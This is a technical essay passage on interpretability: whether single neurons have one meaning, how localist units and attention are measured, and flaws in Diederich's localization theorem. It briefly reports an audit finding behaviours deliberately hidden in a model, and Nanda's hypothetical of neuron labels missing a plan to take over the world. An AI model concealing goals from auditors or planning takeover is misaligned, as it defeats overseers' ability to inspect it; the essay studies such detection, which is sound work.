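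Moving to Qwen3-32B changes both the model and what Cammarata counts. If 90% of poles have one function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one function at each pole, and in some of those the two functions differ.

The table also has no row for a pole with two unrelated jobs, even though such a pole would be the best evidence for superposition. It would presumably count as "not yet understood" until someone found a connection. Cammarata thinks that apparent polysemanticity often reflects a missing explanation, and the "pr" neuron shows that this is sometimes true. But with enough effort, a person can find some connection between almost any two things.

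Cammarata's estimates also depend on whether weak activations are counted. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. When only strong activations are counted, his figure for poles that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%, though he describes the samples as relatively small. He warns against treating any single score as precise, and says he included a number because early readers wanted one.

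### Tests since the essay

Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues published a technical companion on November 10. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by just 2.9%, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations.

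Tigges and colleagues then traced which other parts of the network drove each neuron and which used its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
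- A model guessed the neuron's activations from the description. Putting these guesses in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.
- A model wrote text from the description that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are much better tests than asking whether a list of examples seems to have a theme. But random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "chest pain" would separate medical passages from most of the web, but an auditor would want to know whether the neuron also fires for heartburn. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

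Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship program, provide partly independent support. They looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

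The companion's sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In each of the four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

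A 200-token answer from that model would involve some 57 million neuron activations, whereas Steerling gives an auditor at most 160 concept entries per position. Even if the neurons were readable, an auditor would therefore still need software to select and summarize them, and would have to trust that software.

inneratom-ai also questions how far the companion's figures depend on the model's experts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which is always active, untouched. Counting it, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and a test of the 90% claim itself is still to come.

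### What a label leaves out

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata partly anticipates this objection in the essay. He agrees that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing, but thinks the reason several things share a neuron matters more. If the network groups them because it treats them as similar, he would describe the neuron as having a few related meanings and move on.

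That may be enough for a scientist studying how networks learn, but it is less satisfactory for an audit, where related meanings can call for different actions. If a neuron for chest pain also responded to heartburn, the connection would be easy to understand, but the auditor couldn't tell from that neuron whether the chatbot had recognized an emergency.

Nanda's other objection is that labels for individual neurons can leave out what the neurons do together. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects combines with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. Both labels could be accurate and the auditor would still miss the plan. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology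 Review. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what most parts respond to is much less than knowing what they do together.

Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Explaining the whole network may therefore be easier than isolating something like deception. In its broadest form, this hope is that studying the network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, which he calls highly speculative. Published tests so far mainly concern single neurons and small circuits, so they offer little evidence for or against this idea.

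The audits also only go from a neuron to its function. In a localist representation, someone must also be able to start with a concept, such as chest pain, and find the unit or group of units responsible for it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes another obstacle, which is that models represent the days of the week as a loop and the years of history as a curve, and these shapes extend across many neurons.

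### What this means for localist design

If Cammarata is right, designers have less reason to build concepts into models. The extra layer in Steerling seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, so leaving it out would bring a modest gain. The larger gain would be that auditors could examine models companies already use, provided they had access to the model files. A hospital might still prefer a concept layer because the layer's list of concepts is much shorter and can stay the same between versions.

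His argument bears less on Diederich's design, because the neurons he studies are in the MLPs and the penalties act on attention. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects that no single method will be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects attention and the residual stream to need other tools. Localist attention and readable neurons could work well together. The attention weights would show that information came from "chest pain", and the neurons might show what the model computed from it.

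If Cammarata is wrong and superposition is common, a localist LLM has a serious problem, because its penalties don't stop the MLPs from packing unrelated concepts together. An auditor could see that attention stayed on the right block and still be unable to read what the MLP did with it. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers deal with this more directly, by limiting the connections of every neuron. Concept layers would also become more attractive, but superposition in the layers beneath them would make it hard to tell why the score for chest pain was low.

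## How localist units are defined and measured

Suppose someone claims that one unit in the healthcare chatbot stands for chest pain. An auditor could test this by running messages through the model, some of which mention chest pain, and recording the unit's activation on each. But researchers disagree about which results would confirm the claim. Cammarata relied on judgement, while others use formulas, and a unit can easily count as localist under one formula but not another.

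### The main tests

Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an input x. The strictest test requires every input that contains the concept to activate the unit more than any other input does:

lowest a(x) with the concept > highest a(x) without it

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, define a unit as localist for a concept if all of the concept's inputs score above every other input. The definition comes from earlier work by Bowers, a co-author who defends grandmother cells. A single exception is enough for a unit to fail, even if it is just a mislabelled example. Gale and colleagues therefore also measure how close a unit comes, using the percentage of the concept's inputs that score above every other input, where 100% is a pass.

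Precision and recall allow for exceptions. Both depend on a threshold, above which the unit counts as active:

precision = active inputs with the concept / all active inputs

recall = active inputs with the concept / all inputs with the concept

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed cases. Raising the threshold usually improves precision at the expense of recall.

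A third approach compares averages. If μ₁ is the unit's mean activation on inputs with the concept and μ₀ its mean on all other inputs, then

mean difference index = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀)

The index is 0 if the two means are equal and 1 if the unit is active only for the concept. This assumes that activations are never negative, which is false for many neurons in recent language models. For example, means of 2 and −1 would give an index of 3. One would have to measure the positive and negative activations of such neurons separately.

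These tests all look at what activates the unit. The causal test looks at what the unit does:

effect of removal = performance with the unit − performance without it

The auditor should calculate this separately for inputs with the concept and for the rest.

### One unit, two labels

Here are invented activations for the supposed chest-pain unit on 1,000 messages, of which 10 mention chest pain and 990 don't.

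| Topic of the message | Number of messages | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 8 | 6 |
| Chest pain | 2 | 1 |
| Heartburn | 32 | 8 |
| Anything else | 958 | 0 |

The mean activation is 5.0 for messages that mention chest pain and 0.26 for the others, so the mean difference index is high, at 0.90. With a threshold of 5, recall is also high, at 8 out of 10. But only 8 of the 40 messages that activate the unit mention chest pain, so precision is 0.20. If a hospital used this unit to trigger an alarm, four out of five alarms would be false. The mean difference index is high despite these errors because the 958 zeros lower the average for the other messages.

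The unit also fails the strict test for chest pain, since its lowest activation on messages with the concept is 1 and its highest on messages without it is 8. It passes for heartburn, because all 32 heartburn messages activate it at 8 and no other message activates it above 6. This makes the unit localist for heartburn by the strictest definition. An auditor who tried only the label "chest pain" and only the mean difference would have mislabeled it.

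AUC, which Guide Labs used for Steerling's known concepts, can also be high for an imprecise unit. The invented unit's AUC for chest pain is 958/990, or 96.8%, slightly higher than Steerling's. Steerling's concept scores may be far more precise than this unit, but their AUC can't show that.

Now suppose that the chatbot gives sound advice on 9 of the 10 chest-pain messages and 900 of the other 990. After the heartburn unit is removed, it gives sound advice on only 4 of the chest-pain messages, while its results on the others stay the same. Overall accuracy falls only from 90.9% to 90.4%, but accuracy on chest pain falls from 90% to 40%. The chatbot evidently relies on the heartburn unit to answer questions about chest pain. A unit can therefore be a poor detector of a concept and still strongly affect how the model handles that concept.

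### Butterflies in an image network

Gale and colleagues compared the measures on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers as it processed the 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly, and no unit passed the strict test.

The other measures gave very different results for the same network. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in the last hidden layer, and 1,487 of them had a mean difference index above 0.9. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, even though precision was calculated generously, from just the 60 images that activated each unit most. On the softer version of the strict test, even the best unit responded more strongly to only 8% of the images in its class than to all images outside it.

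Monarch butterflies made up 59 of one unit's 60 most activating images, so the unit easily met the 75% standard that earlier researchers had set for an "object detector". But 72 of the data set's 1,241 pictures of Monarchs didn't activate it at all. With a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all false alarms, the unit detected about 5% of the Monarch pictures. With the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, roughly 99% of the images that activated the unit were of something else. Gale and colleagues concluded that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in pictures of Monarchs than in other pictures.

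The hidden unit with the highest mean difference index, 0.94, had only 11 images of its supposed class among the 100 that activated it most. The index can also be high for two classes at once. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most. The index can also be far too low, since a unit that was always at 1.0 for chest pain and at 0.9 for everything else would pass the strict test with an index of 0.05.

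People's impressions were no more reliable. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers computer-generated images designed to activate a unit strongly. For one unit, all the volunteers saw dogs, but the mean difference was largest for the class "monitor". Volunteers agreed on an object for fewer than 5% of the units tested in the hidden layers, compared with 59% in the output layer, where training assigns each unit to a class.

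Bowers and other colleagues had previously found units that passed the strict test in small networks trained to recall a series of words. No such units appeared when the same kind of network learned words one at a time. His explanation is that overlapping codes become ambiguous when a network has to hold several items at once, as when chest pain and cough cancelled out in the chatbot's two shared units. AlexNet only has to identify one image at a time, but a language model has to keep track of many things together, so his explanation would be a reason to expect some dedicated units in it. Gale and colleagues caution that the word networks were also much smaller than AlexNet, which could equally explain the difference.

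### Whether selective units matter

Researchers also disputed whether networks need selective units. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from three image networks by setting their activations to zero, and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity, measured by the mean difference index. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network for small colour photographs, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm, although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and warned that studying them could mislead researchers about how a network works.

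They used the measure that Gale and colleagues later criticized, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because a measure of how much information a unit carries about all the classes gave similar results. The choice of what to count as damage seems more important.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and 23 on youth hostels. In general, the more selective a unit was, the more accuracy fell on the class most affected by its removal. A large loss on one class in 365 barely changes the average, so removing a unit can have little effect on overall accuracy and still badly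 damage one class. For an auditor who cares about chest pain, the relevant result is the one for that concept.

A single unit still held only part of the information the network used to recognize a class. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most important units for each class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28% after five were removed and more than 40% after ten.

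Removing one unit can also make it look unimportant when another unit carries the same information (Leavitt and Morcos, *Selectivity considered harmful*, 2020). Removal also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), these experiments showed that networks don't need to become selective for classes, and that selectivity sometimes makes them worse. The experiments used image classes, but they suggest that designers who want dedicated units can't count on ordinary training to produce them.

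The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, so a removal result is hard to interpret without knowing which value was used.

### Scoring labels automatically

A language model has far too many units for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have a model write each label and guess activations from it, as in the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL. The usual score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations:

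correlation = average of (a − mean a)(c − mean c) / (spread of a × spread of c)

Here a is the real activation, c is the guessed activation, and the spreads are standard deviations. The same formula can score the label against human annotations if c is set to 1 for messages about chest pain and 0 for others. The invented unit then scores 0.31 for "chest pain", which is much more sensible than 0.90.

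Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures on image and language models. They started with units for which they had a correct or best-fitting label, then spoiled the label in two ways. They made it too narrow by deleting half of its examples at random, or too broad by adding an equal number of false ones. A good measure should give the spoiled label a lower score. The table shows how often this happened for some of the measures. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. The table keeps the definitions given above.)

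| Measure | Score fell when label was too narrow | Score fell when label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in means | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| AUC, as calculated above | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.32 for the invented unit and the label "chest pain". That label is too narrow because the unit also responds to heartburn, so recall, the difference in means and AUC were the wrong measures to rely on here.

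Precision has the opposite problem, because it doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. If a unit responds only to chest pain, every message that activates it also fits the label "pain", so "pain" gets perfect precision. Asking people whether a unit's top examples fit its label has the same weakness.

The last row of the table affects automated scoring. To save money, researchers often score a label on a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate the unit most and half are random. Suppose that, out of 1,000 messages, 10 mention chest pain and activate the unit, while 50 mention other pain and don't. A sample of the 10 active messages and 10 chosen at random from the other 990 has about a 59% chance of including none of the 50 messages that would show "pain" is too broad a label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures on units whose function was already known and found that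 correlation was the best at distinguishing right labels from wrong ones. Its average score was 0.88 out of 1, but this fell to 0.66 with the cheaper sampling.

The 2023 project that labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons included this kind of sampling, but Oikarinen and colleagues cite later work that found rather low F1 scores for some of the project's highest-scoring labels. They also find that tests on text generated from a label favour labels that are too narrow, because such text can't reveal what else activates the unit. One of the tests that Tigges and colleagues ran in 2026 has this problem, because it used passages that a model wrote to activate neurons very strongly. Their test that replaces a neuron's activations with guesses based on its label is less prone to this problem, since a wrong guess on any passage could damage the model's predictions.

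Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active for 95% of messages about chest pain and 1% of other messages. In a test set with equal numbers of both, its precision is 99%. If only one message in 100 is about chest pain, as a hospital might find, its precision falls to 49%. A precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of test inputs that contained the concept.

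### One unit or a group

When applied to one unit at a time, none of these measures can detect that a concept has a dedicated group of units instead of a single one. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) developed a test that can in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*. They gave BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers per token in each layer, short sentences that differed in features such as tense, or whether the sentence was a question. They measured how well these features predicted the differences in activation between sentences, first for each unit and then for the whole layer. Some single units should be about as predictable as the whole layer if a feature is local, whereas every unit should be much less predictable than the layer if the feature is distributed.

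The typical unit became less predictable from the fourth layer on, but a growing number of exceptional units were nearly as predictable as their layer. In the fifth layer, Jalouzot and colleagues found four clusters of units, each dominated by one feature, such as tense. But the best predictions came from groups of between 10 and 100 units. This fits localist representation by groups better than by single units, at least for a few grammatical features in one model. Such a result is also much harder to obtain than reading a feature from a layer, since a simple classifier could recover all four main features almost perfectly from every layer.

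### Attention entropy and pointer fidelity

Diederich's designs act on attention, and he measures how localist they are in a different way. One measure is attention entropy, which his recruitment algorithm also uses. In bits, the formula is:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ

If all the attention is on one position, the entropy H is 0 bits. If it is spread evenly over N positions, each weight is 1/N and H is log₂ N, which is 3 bits for 8 positions and 10 bits for 1,024. 2ᴴ is often easier to interpret, because it is the number of equally weighted positions that would give the same entropy.

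Pointer fidelity, which *Localist LLMs* (2025) also defines, is the share of attention that falls on the correct positions:

fidelity = average over positions of Σ aⱼ, counting only the correct j

The two can diverge completely. These are invented attention weights for two heads as the chatbot replies to "Chest pain began after heavy lifting".

| Word | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.40 | 0.03 |
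| pain | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| began | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| after | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| heavy | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| lifting | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both heads have the same entropy, 2.06 bits, because entropy depends on the sizes of the weights and not on their positions. If the correct positions are "Chest" and "pain", head A has a fidelity of 0.70 and head B has a fidelity of 0.05.

However, someone has to decide which positions are correct. A doctor might reasonably add "heavy" and "lifting" to the list, since they suggest a strained muscle, and this would raise head A's fidelity to 0.95 without any change in the model. The list may be fairly obvious for a rule such as "if chest pain, then advise emergency care", but for most sentences in ordinary text, no rule determines what the model should attend to.

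Diederich's experiments avoided this by changing the definition. In the first set, reported in *First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (2025), Diederich multiplied the attention on each anchor by a weight for the anchor's importance. The result can exceed 1, so it is no longer a share. A program chose the anchors from the model's attention patterns and based the weights on how much attention each anchor received. This makes the measure partly circular, because a position counts as important when the model attends to it.

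In the GPT-2 experiments, Diederich measured fidelity by how well attention respected the boundaries between blocks. This measure needs no list of correct positions, but it can't distinguish useful attention from useless attention within a block. It also needs a baseline. In the earlier six-word example, 2.2 of the 6 units of attention crossed a boundary, so the share that stayed inside was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for a head that spread its attention evenly over all the available words. The first two words can't attend outside their block, which raises any head's score on a short text.

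Entropy and fidelity measure where attention goes, and neither can establish what a unit stands for. For example, a head that always attends to the previous word has an entropy of 0 whatever the conversation is about.

### Attention sinks

Many heads in trained transformers put most of their attention on the first token or first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call these positions attention sinks. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Every later position can attend to the first token, and if the head copies almost nothing from it, doing so has little effect on the rest of the computation.

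A sink produces very low entropy. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the first of 20 tokens and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.5 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for even attention. Such a head may contribute almost nothing, even though its low entropy makes it look highly focused. A sink can also raise pointer fidelity if the correct positions include the start of the text, which could easily happen when a company puts its rules at the beginning of a prompt.

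This makes one of Diederich's examples hard to interpret. He gave his GPT-2 model a sentence that begins "The neural network detected suspicious activity" and ends with a safety alert. In the last layer, the final full stop placed 58.4% of its attention on the block "The neural network" and only 5.1% on "detected suspicious activity". Diederich concludes that the model based its safety decision mainly on the subject of the sentence. But that block also contains the first token, and a sink would produce much the same pattern. The percentages are totals for whole blocks, so they don't separate "The" from "neural network". One way to check would be to put an unrelated sentence in front. If most of the attention moved to the new first word, that would point to a sink.

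### What a claim should report

Anyone who says that a unit is localist for a concept should report at least the following:

- The exact unit or group of units, the concept, and how they decided which test inputs contain the concept.
- The number of inputs with and without the concept, in proportions close to those in real use, including near misses such as heartburn.
- Precision and recall on these inputs, at a threshold chosen on different data, and whether the unit passes the strict test.
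- The same scores for the concept that fits the unit second best.
- The effect of removing the unit, both on inputs with the concept and on the rest, and what value replaced its activation.

Reports on an attention head should also give its entropy with the maximum possible for texts of that length, its fidelity with the score uniform attention would get, and the list of correct positions with the name of whoever compiled it. They should state the share of attention on the first token separately, so that readers can recognize an attention sink.

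## Whether the proofs of localization hold

If Diederich's theorem held, an auditor could check a few numbers and know where the attention would go for every input. The proof uses a correct and useful fact about the softmax function, but the steps that link this fact to the penalties don't work as written. A revision could repair several of them.

### What the theorem claims

Diederich's original version concerns the global minimum of the training loss, which is the set of weights with the lowest possible loss. The recruitment paper of 20 October 2025 extends the claim to every stationary point, meaning any set of weights at which the loss has zero slope in every direction. Diederich has not revised that paper, and nobody appears to have published a reply or correction.

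According to the theorem, if the penalty α on each block is at least a threshold λ*, then a head's query and key weights are zero outside a single block, and its attention concentrates on that block. The threshold is

λ* = 2LRσ√|X| / (τ(1 − ρ)) × exp(−δ/τ)

*AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (Diederich, 2025) repeats this formula and explains its assumptions. L limits how quickly the loss can change, R limits the size of the embeddings, and σ limits how much they vary within a block. |X| is the number of positions in the block, and ρ is the highest correlation between blocks, which must be below 1. The most important assumption is that every query has a margin of at least δ between the right block's anchors and all other anchors.

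Two bounds accompany the theorem. For a text with N positions,

pointer fidelity ≥ 1 − N exp(−δ/τ)

attention entropy ≤ log₂|A| + N exp(−δ/τ) (1 + log₂ N) / ln 2

where |A| is the number of anchors in the right block. The entropy bound also requires exp(δ/τ) to be at least 2N.

### Why a margin concentrates attention

Write r for exp(δ/τ). Suppose that the right block has m anchors, that M other positions compete with them, and that every anchor scores at least δ higher than every competitor. Each competitor then gets at most 1/r as much attention as any anchor, so

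attention on competitors ≤ M / (M + mr)

This is the sound part of the proof, and it holds for any model with softmax attention. With Diederich's localist settings, δ = 2 and τ = 0.1, r is about 485 million. If there were a single anchor and 100 competitors, the competitors would together receive only about two ten-millionths of the attention.

The original version left out the number of competitors and gave the bound as 1/r. If r is 200 and one anchor faces 100 competitors, each δ behind, the competitors can together take a third of the attention, not the 1/200 that bound allows. The fidelity bound in AILA avoids this mistake by including the number of positions, N. For the same 101 positions, it guarantees a fidelity of at least 0.495, and the actual figure is 0.667.

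Diederich also originally defined the margin as an average over queries, which doesn't ensure that each query attends to the right position. Suppose each query has one right and one wrong position, and half of a head's queries have a margin of 6 while the other half have a margin of −2. The average margin is 2, but at τ = 0.1 half of the queries put nearly all their attention on the wrong position. The later papers fix this too by requiring the margin for every query.

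The later version still has a gap. Its margin assumption compares anchors only with other anchors, while its bounds cover every position in the text. If the right block's two anchors score 2 and all other anchors score 0, the margin is 2, as the theorem requires. But an ordinary word in another block that scores 3 would get more than 99.9% of the attention at τ = 0.1. AILA's blocks had five tokens and typically three to five anchors, so up to two words per block could do this. Extending the assumption to all competing positions would close the gap but make the margin harder to achieve.

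### The entropy bound

Even with the stronger assumption, the entropy bound is slightly wrong. Texts in AILA's experiments have 64 positions. If one anchor scores 0.8 higher than the other 63 positions at τ = 0.1, the ratio r is 2,981, which is above the required 128. The upper bound is then 0.217 bits, but the actual entropy is 0.269 bits.

The mistake arises because a small weight w adds w log₂(1/w) to the entropy, and the logarithm grows as w shrinks. A larger margin therefore reduces the leaked entropy slightly more slowly than it reduces the leaked attention. The original proof made a related mistake by replacing −w ln w with w/e. For w = 0.01, −w ln w is 0.046 but w/e is 0.004. Replacing log₂ N with δ/τ corrects the bound whenever δ is at least τ, and the corrected bound in the example is 0.279 bits.

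The leakage term grows slightly faster than linearly with the length of the text, not logarithmically as Diederich writes, because N multiplies the logarithm. Going from 64 to 8,192 tokens makes the term 256 times larger. He is right that a modest increase in the margin can compensate. At τ = 0.1, an increase of about 0.55 would be enough.

These corrections are small, and the bound would still be strict if its assumptions held. With five anchors and negligible leakage, the bound is about 2.3 bits, far below the 5.36 bits that Diederich measured in his most localist model.

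### The margin does the work

The derivation of these bounds doesn't use the penalties. Attention concentrates whenever the margin holds, even if every α is zero, and without the margin the bounds guarantee nothing, however large the α values are. The theorem therefore needs to derive the margin, but it assumes it instead.

Diederich relies on choosing anchors carefully to produce a margin, and on strengthening it whenever the external checker finds a violation. These suggestions are reasonable, but the loss in the theorem has no term for the margin, and the proof doesn't show that training would create one.

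The penalties can even reduce the margin. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so halving the query and key weights cuts every score to a quarter. A margin of 2 becomes 0.5, and at τ = 0.1 the ratio r falls from 485 million to 148. Training might counteract this if concentrated attention improved prediction enough, but that depends on the text, and the penalty does not guarantee it.

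A revision could add a loss term that penalizes any margin below the target. The designer could then train for concentration directly, and an auditor could measure how often the trained model achieved it. This still wouldn't prove that the margin holds on new text, because the scores depend on the words a user types.

### Diederich's settings and his own formula

To compare Diederich's recommended settings with the threshold, suppose L, R and σ are all 1, ρ is 0.5 and blocks have five positions.

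| | Localist settings | Distributed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Margin δ | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Temperature τ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Threshold λ* | 0.00000018 | 8.1 |
| Recommended α | at least 10 | 0.01 |

The recommended localist α is about 54 million times the threshold. Even the distributed α of 0.01 is about 54,000 times the localist threshold, so according to the formula the penalty hardly matters once the margin is 2 and the temperature is 0.1. Different constants would change these figures, but only enormous ones would offset a factor of 54 million.

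With τ = 0.1 and the same constants, the threshold for α reaches 10 when the margin is about 0.22. The ratio r is then only about 9, and for 64 positions the bound guarantees only that fidelity is at least −6, which is useless because fidelity can't be negative. The recommended penalty may still be a good choice in practice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and Diederich lists testing the threshold formulas on real data as future work.

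The formula also behaves strangely at high temperatures. With a margin of 2, raising the temperature from 2 to 20 spreads attention out but cuts the threshold λ* to about a quarter of its value. This happens because λ* is meant to measure how strongly the prediction loss pulls on a group of weights. A high temperature weakens that pull, so a small penalty can set the weights to zero, but this doesn't make attention more concentrated.

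### What zero weights do to attention

In AILA, Diederich gives each block the rows of the query matrix that correspond to the block's positions. But the matrix in that experiment has 256 rows, one for each entry of the embedding, so no query weights belong to a position and the penalty has no weights to act on.

Even if such weights existed, driving a block's weights to zero would spread its queries' attention evenly over every position they can attend to, whereas Diederich says it prevents them from attending to other blocks and imposes a "hard semantic constraint". A query made of zeros has a score of 0 with every key, and softmax gives equal scores equal weights. The last of 64 positions would therefore put about 8% of its attention on its own five-word block and 92% on the rest of the text. Its margin would be zero, which contradicts the assumption that δ is positive. A score of zero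 stops a query from attending to a position only if the right positions score much higher.

The original definition avoids the problem with rows, because each block, such as symptoms or treatments, has its own entries of the embedding. A head whose weights are zero outside the symptom entries would compare positions using only those entries. This restriction might help an auditor, but it limits which features the head uses, not which words it attends to. If three symptom words score 2 and 97 other words score 0, the symptom words together get only 19% of the attention at τ = 1. For attention to concentrate on the symptom words, their scores must again exceed the others by enough to outweigh the number of other words.

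This version would also be hard to maintain beyond the first layer. The feed-forward networks and the other heads can write to any entry of the residual stream, so in later layers the entries reserved for symptoms might contain information about treatments. A designer would have to restrict what those parts write as well.

### Whether training must reach zero weights

The proof uses a standard condition for penalties of this kind. At a stationary point, the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to a group of weights has size at most α if the group is zero and exactly α if it is not. Diederich shows that the gradient on the wrong blocks is smaller than α and concludes that their weights are zero, but he states only the half of the condition about groups that are already zero. That half shows that zero weights can be stationary, but it doesn't rule out other stationary points.

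A toy model with one query weight q and one key weight k shows the difference. Let its total loss be

(1 − qk)² + 0.1 (|q| + |k|)

With both weights at zero, the loss is 1, and any small change raises it. Setting both to 0.01, for example, gives 1.0018. But the loss is only about 0.20 when both weights are about 0.97, which is also a stationary point. A model that starts near zero could get stuck there, while one that starts elsewhere could find the better solution.

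The same thing can happen to a whole attention head. If its query and key weights are all zero, changing only one set does not affect the scores, because the other set is still zero. The gradient of the prediction loss is therefore zero for both sets, and this point is stationary for any positive α. The theorem's conclusion holds, since the weights are zero outside the right block, but the head spreads its attention evenly over the whole text.

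A revised proof could use the other half of the condition, that non-zero weights require a pull of exactly α. If the pull on a wrong block were always strictly below α, that block's weights would have to be zero. The proof would then need a reliable limit on the pull, and Diederich's argument for his limit has a gap. He argues that the weights that read the wrong block's features can have little effect on the loss because little attention goes to that block, but this ignores the attention within the right block.

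Suppose that the healthcare chatbot divides its attention equally between two anchors in the symptom block, one for chest pain and one for fever, and that the user has also mentioned a heart drug. The head could use the treatment entries in its query to shift attention towards chest pain, even though it never attends to the drug's name. If the two anchors' keys differ by 2 in one entry and the query's treatment entry is 1, then at τ = 0.1 changing a single weight from 0 to 0.01 moves the attention from 50:50 to about 55:45. The pull on that weight, meaning how fast the loss falls as the weight grows from zero, is 5 times the rate at which the loss falls as attention moves. Even if that rate were 0.001, the pull would be 0.005, about 27,000 times the localist threshold in the table, so a penalty just above λ* would not keep this weight at zero.

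An α of 10 probably would, so a theorem with a much larger threshold might be provable. It would have to limit the size of the keys and include the attention within the right block. It would also apply only to stationary points where the margin already holds, so it would not rule out a head that relies on the wrong block, which has no such margin.

In practice, ordinary gradient descent also tends to step over zero, because the unsquared norm has a sharp corner there, although Diederich calls the penalty smooth and differentiable. With α = 10 and a step size of 0.0003, a weight of 0.001 moves to −0.002, then back to 0.001, and keeps alternating. A standard fix, called a proximal step, sets a group of weights to zero whenever the penalty would otherwise push it past zero. A revised training procedure could easily include this step.

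### How many blocks and models the system can recruit

The recruitment paper also claims that the system eventually stops adding blocks, because each new block must lower the total cost by at least θ and the cost can't fall below zero. This is a good argument if the training data stay the same and each block lowers the cost by as much as the system estimated.

The limit on new blocks that Diederich derives from it is too low. He takes the starting cost to be at most ln N, the highest possible entropy in nats, but the cost uses penalized entropy, which adds a squared term when attention is widely spread. For 1,024 tokens, ln N is 6.9. With three anchors, ε = 0.2 and c₁ = 1, evenly spread attention has a penalized entropy of 38.7. If θ is 0.5, Diederich's formula allows at most 14 new blocks. In the earlier example, each new block of three anchors had to reduce the cost by more than 1.90 nats,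 so the true limit with these numbers would be 20. Using the right starting cost in the formula would correct the error.

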